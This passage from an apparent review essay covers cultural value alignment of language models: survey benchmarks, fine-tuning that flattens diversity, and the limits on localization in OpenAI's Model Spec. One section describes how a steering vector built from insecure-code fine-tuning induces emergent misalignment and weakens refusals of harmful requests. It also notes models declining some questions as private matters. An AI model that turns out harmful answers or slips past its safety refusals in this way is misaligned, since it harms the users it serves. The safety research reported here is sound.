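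The results for the reversed format are more informative than the averages. Reversing the scale lowered GPT-4o's soft accuracy for Bangladesh from 85.0 to 61.9 percent but raised GPT-4's for Germany from 68.9 to 74.7 percent. With only ten questions, a few changed answers can determine which model or format scores highest.

Kabir and colleagues found a similar advantage for open answers on Hofstede's questionnaire, but the open format may not explain it, because their open version also changed the question. Both versions used the same persona. With listed options, the model had to say how important something was, while in the open version it had to give an opinion on a claim about what matters to "the Germans". The open task is closer to a prediction about a country, and predictions worked better than personas in most of Wedgwood and colleagues' tests.

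Some open-ended answers could not be converted to a score because the models said that faith or abortion was a private matter. This happened with about 5 to 7 percent of answers for Germany and the United States and never for Bangladesh. Kabir and colleagues interpret this as an accurate reflection of societies that value individual choice. The models could also be reverting to their usual caution when they answer for a Western country. Asking Germans the same open questions would help decide between these explanations.

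### Starting from what people would ask

*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* also replaces fixed options, looking instead for values in a model's longer writing. Such methods still need evidence of what people from the culture would consider a good answer. Yao and colleagues collected this evidence from participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for their Re³Culture dataset, released in October 2026.

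Participants choose a question they consider important to their culture, distinctive of it and realistic. They rank the values that should guide the answer, write the answer themselves and list what a response should avoid. They do this for both their own views and what they think their community expects. The dataset contains answers to more than 6,000 such questions.

The ranked values let researchers check why an answer is suitable. A judge model rated 95.3 percent of the written answers as consistent with the participants' values. When the researchers swapped the top two values but left the answer alone, the share fell to 84.5 percent, so the order contains information. Participants' questionnaire profiles predicted which of two values came first only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

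Asking people which of two model answers they prefer is easier but reveals much less about their values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons users gave for such choices in an existing collection of conversations on values and controversial topics. Only 11.4 percent mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. People could therefore prefer a culturally adapted answer just because it is better written.

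The gains from prompting seem to partly survive this stricter test. Telling models which culture or demographic group to answer for brought their value profiles closer to those of the participants, and Yao and colleagues report the same conclusion for questionnaires and written answers. A random group of participants still represented the community better than any simulation. The simulated people were too alike and resembled adults under 45 more than older adults.

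Re³Culture may miss cultural differences that language models don't reproduce. Before participants saw the questions, Yao and colleagues used language models to filter them, keeping only those on which the models gave clearly different answers for different cultures. A question that people in Japan and Korea answer differently, for example, may have been removed because the models gave similar answers for both. Letting participants write some of the questions from scratch would show how much the filter removed.

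The separate record of community expectations is especially useful for advice. An employee in Seoul may think that everyone should contradict a bad manager, but still needs to know how colleagues will react. In nearly all the cultures tested, the simulated answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they believed themselves. This is a drawback when a model is used in place of survey respondents, but it may be an advantage when someone asks how to behave at work.

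## What cultural adaptation costs

A method can pass all these checks and still make a model worse. It might bring the average answer closer to Vietnam's by making the model give every Vietnamese persona the same reply, or it might weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Even a method that works as intended might reproduce a majority view that harms some of the people it describes. Most papers that propose a method test for few of these problems, though Dang and colleagues checked exam scores, which fell by up to 7.8 points.

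### Alignment and diversity

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, examined whether models that match people more closely also make them more alike. They put 31 World Values Survey questions to six small open models. Each prompt described a real respondent from one of 14 countries, including their age, sex, region, social class, education and marital status. Each model received two scores:

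alignment = average similarity between the model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer

diversity = average of (1 − similarity) between the model's answers for two personas from different countries.

For rating scales, similarity is soft accuracy. For other questions, it is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 if they are not. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the answers of 20 other people per country and repeated the test. A second version left out the American and Australian answers. These are the diversity scores, multiplied by 100:

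| Model | Persona prompt only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned without US and Australian answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The real respondents had a diversity score of 37.9. Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but all the models' diversity scores fell below 11. The tuned models used an average of only 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" for every persona, although 53.8 percent of people chose "Trust somewhat".

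Part of this trade-off comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose that 60 percent of people in each of two countries answer yes to a question. A model that always says yes scores 60 for alignment and 0 for diversity. A model that says yes for a random 60 percent of personas matches the distribution of answers in both countries exactly and scores 48 for diversity, the same as the real people, but only 52 for alignment. The more accurate model therefore gets the lower alignment score, which may be why, across the six models, higher alignment already went with lower diversity before any fine-tuning (correlation −0.91).

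The example also shows that the human score of 37.9 partly reflects disagreement between individuals. The two imaginary countries are identical, yet their people score 48, because individuals disagree in ways that can't be predicted from the age and education in a persona prompt. A model can therefore score well below 37.9 without missing any cultural difference. Still, a tuned model that gives nearly the same answers for Nigeria and New Zealand has clearly lost some of the cultural differences between them.

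The cause of the loss is less clear. One possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues always took each model's most likely answer, so a model that gave "yes" a probability of 60 percent for everyone would look unanimous. They suggest a deeper cause, that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. In most settings, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons that were most active before tuning were still among the most active afterwards. They acknowledge that this does not establish a cause, and they did not rule out the simpler explanation.

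Some groups lost more than others. Qwen2.5's alignment with the Nigerian group that the models represented worst fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure across all the model families, but three of the six models improved for this group when the training data included every country. All six got worse only when the data left out Americans and Australians, so removing those Western answers did not protect this minority.

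The results are mildly encouraging for training-free methods. With persona prompts alone, the frozen models had 46 to 82 percent of the diversity found among people, far more than the fine-tuned models, and a developer can remove a prompt as soon as it causes problems. But the study tested only persona prompts and one kind of fine-tuning, not steering, survey examples or adjustments to answer scores. It also had no condition without personas, so the effect of the prompts themselves on diversity is unknown. Other training-free methods may also reduce diversity, since naming a country made models' stories more alike, and Abels and colleagues' simulated populations showed too much agreement.

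The diversity score also doesn't measure the loss of variety within a country, which is the kind of flattening that national methods seem most likely to cause. It compares only personas from different countries, so a model that gave all Jordanians one answer and all New Zealanders another could score well. A steering vector for Jordan pushes every answer in the same direction, whoever is asking. Comparing personas from the same country would show how much variety is lost.

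### Side effects of steering

Steering could also change behaviour that has nothing to do with culture. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow, harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can do the same without changing the weights.

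They fine-tuned a copy of a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same prompts, and averaged the difference between their hidden states. They then added this vector to the original model at a few middle layers, with a strength of 3, and gave it harmful requests from two safety tests. These are the percentages of responses on one of the tests, HEx-PHI, that were both harmful and coherent:

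| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |

In all six models, the vector did more damage than the fine-tuning it came from. StrongREJECT, the other test, gave the same result, with rates of 11 to 58 percent for the steered models. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made Qwen3.5-27B more harmful.

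None of the vectors was cultural. As a control, the researchers built a vector from secure code in the same way. With it, Qwen3.5-27B gave no harmful responses on either test and almost all its answers were coherent, so the danger depends on what the vector contains. A vector built from harmless questions with and without "I live in Turkey" seems closer to the secure-code vector than to the insecure-code vector.

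Cultural vectors may still be unsafe. Cao and colleagues cite studies in which even random vectors made models more likely to answer harmful requests, and in which steering a model to follow formatting instructions made attacks on its safeguards more successful. Safety also depends heavily on the steering strength. In a separate test with earlier layers, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3 percent at a strength of 1 to 37.4 percent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5 because the text had become gibberish. A developer who tunes the strength for each country, as Dang and colleagues did, should repeat the safety test at every setting and check that the answers still make sense.

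Both tests of misalignment measure only whether a model answers harmful requests. The earlier research on misalignment was mainly about models that gave disturbing answers to innocent questions, even when they could still refuse harmful ones. Innocent questions matter more for cultural steering, because most people who ask about a manager or a wedding gift have no harmful purpose.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

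There is some evidence that cultural skill and general good behaviour can improve together. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) introduced a set of 1,500 English questions on topics from festivals to video games and used other models as judges. Helpfulness is the share of comparisons that a model's answer won, and honesty is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The unsafe share includes culturally insensitive answers. The last column counts answers that use stereotypes, treat a varied culture as uniform, are too cautious or apply a norm in the wrong context.

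| Model | Helpfulness | Unsafe | Honesty | Any cultural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturePark (culturally fine-tuned) | 80.1% | 9.4% | 76.7% | 36.4% |
| CultureLLM (culturally fine-tuned) | 78.9% | 10.3% | 75.7% | 41.2% |
| H³Fusion (general alignment) | 76.3% | 11.5% | 73.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% | 14.5% | 71.6% | 54.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81.3% | 8.9% | 78.4% | not reported |

The culturally tuned models did better than the other open models on every measure, so there is no sign of a trade-off. But the study did not compare the same model before and after cultural tuning, and Claude 3 Opus, which was not culturally tuned, did slightly better than both tuned models. General ability may explain much of the difference. The safety measure also favors culturally skilled models because it counts insensitive answers as unsafe. None of the models used a training-free cultural method,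 so the study provides little evidence about the trade-offs of prompting or steering.

Kashyap and colleagues also judge answers differently from the survey studies. One of their examples asks whether every family gathering should serve alcohol. Their preferred answer is that practices vary and that hosts should consider their guests' religion and preferences. A model that matched one country's majority perfectly could do badly by this standard.

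### The argument over majority values

The main argument for adapting models is that an unadapted model is not neutral. Dao-Sy and colleagues mention a hospital assistant that helps a family decide how much risk an ageing parent should be allowed to take, and a moderation system that decides whether a post mocking a religion stays up. Neither question has a factual answer, so the model's default preferences shape the outcome. If those preferences are closest to one population's, a model used in a hundred countries applies them everywhere. The people affected cannot see this default and can do little to change it.

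The main argument against cultural adaptation is that a survey majority can be wrong. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, and the model answered that it never is. Among survey respondents, 91 percent in New Zealand gave that answer, but only 23 percent did in Tajikistan. Adapting the model to Tajikistan would mean making it less opposed to domestic violence, and this would improve every survey-based score described so far.

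Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this conflict more broadly. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They gave five models questions from the World Values Survey without naming a country and had three models judge whether each answer violated a human rights charter. These are the percentages of answers judged to violate at least one article:

| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
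|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| ASEAN (South-East Asia) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Arab Charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African Charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that as models represent more cultures, they become more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs. BLOOM and Qwen, the two models least like WEIRD countries, violated the Universal Declaration 2 to 4 percentage points more often than GPT-4. But GPT-3.5, the model closest to WEIRD countries overall, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and slightly worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. It also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. GPT-4 did best under every charter, which may have more to do with its training or ability than with its cultural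 leaning.

The judging is also open to question. Zhou and colleagues report that it was 91 percent accurate on a sample of 150 answers, but if about one in seven of those answers was a violation, a judge that never found any would have been right about 86 percent of the time. Some of the supposed violations are not endorsements. One question asked how often elections in the respondent's country prevent opposition candidates from running, and the judges counted "fairly often" as a violation of political rights, even though that answer is true in some countries.

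The study therefore does not show that adapting a model to a country makes it violate human rights more often, and none of its prompts asked for this. The domestic violence example is better evidence because it shows directly what matching a country more closely would require.

Even when a majority view is harmless, the person asking may not share it. Dao-Sy and colleagues write that a system must never infer someone's values from their nationality. A developer who detects that a user is in Jordan and adds "You are a citizen of Jordan" to the prompt comes close to doing that, unless the user can see and change the instruction.

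Minorities within a country have a further reason to object. DISCA left at least one of its four personas worse off, by its own measure of gains and losses, in about half of the crash dilemmas on two models (51.4 and 53.3 percent). The personas are synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often real people are harmed, and none of the personas represents a religious or ethnic minority.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that an unadapted model also excludes some people's views, and that basic rights are not necessarily a Western imposition. Zhou and colleagues point out that the Asian, Arab and African human rights charters all commit to dignity and equality. A developer could adapt a model to local customs and use the region's own charter to set the limits. That seems more defensible than using a single worldwide default or simply matching survey answers, although people would still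 disagree about how to interpret the charter.

### Reporting, advising and deciding

Much of this dispute depends on how the model uses the majority view. If a researcher asks what people in Tajikistan think about domestic violence, the model should report the survey result accurately, however unpleasant. Hiding it would make the problem harder to study. The human rights objection is weak in this case, but flattening is a serious error, because reporting only the majority view leaves out the 23 percent who said that violence is never justified.

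Advice is more complicated because it has to serve the person who asks. Suppose a gay employee asks whether to come out at work in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality. A model that defaults to Danish values might recommend coming out, which could get the employee fired. A model that adopted the majority's values might imply that being gay is shameful. Good advice would explain how colleagues are likely to react and what the law allows, then leave the choice to the employee. To give such advice, a model needs information about local norms but doesn't have to adopt them. Both sides of the dispute should be able to accept this approach. Most of their remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give local custom when the user hasn't said what they want.

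The conflict is sharpest when a model makes decisions about other people. If most people in a country agree that men should be the ones to provide for the family, a hiring tool aligned with their views might rank women lower, and the accuracy of the survey would not justify this. Dao-Sy and colleagues write that "Alignment is not legitimacy", meaning that matching a population's views closely does not show that the majority view ought to govern a decision. They call for ethical review and for involving the people affected.

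Refusing to adapt doesn't solve the problem either, because a moderation system has to apply some standard to the post that mocks a religion, and the model's default has no more authority than the survey. I think the standard should come from law or from a public body that people can challenge. Dao-Sy and colleagues also suggest abstaining or referring the decision to someone else when personas strongly disagree. That would be a weak safeguard in DISCA's current form, since its personas usually favour the same side.

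### OpenAI's limits on local adaptation

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sets a similar limit. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localization may not override any rule above the lowest level of authority, except to comply with the law. One of the protected rules is objectivity, which means the model should describe laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a side. The model should still clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery or genocide, are wrong.

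The rules also guard against cultural condescension. One example is a question about the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value these councils and notes that some of their rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. An answer saying that modern courts should probably replace them breaks the rule.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies these limits to national versions of ChatGPT, such as a pilot for students in Estonia. Localization may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The page also says that locally relevant AI should reflect cultural norms and values, which is hard to do through tone alone. For example, telling an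 employee in Copenhagen to speak up and one in Osaka to wait changes the substance of the advice. A model can reflect local norms within these limits if it gives everyone the same facts about both countries and changes only which ones it applies to the user's situation.

These limits do not bind most of the developers who would use the methods described so far. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the limits but does not require it. A developer may instruct a model to argue for one side of a moral question without the user knowing. OpenAI leaves so much to others because it does not want to end up "adjudicating morality" for everyone. Developers who use steering mostly run open models themselves, so OpenAI's rules do not apply and they alone decide how far to follow the local majority.
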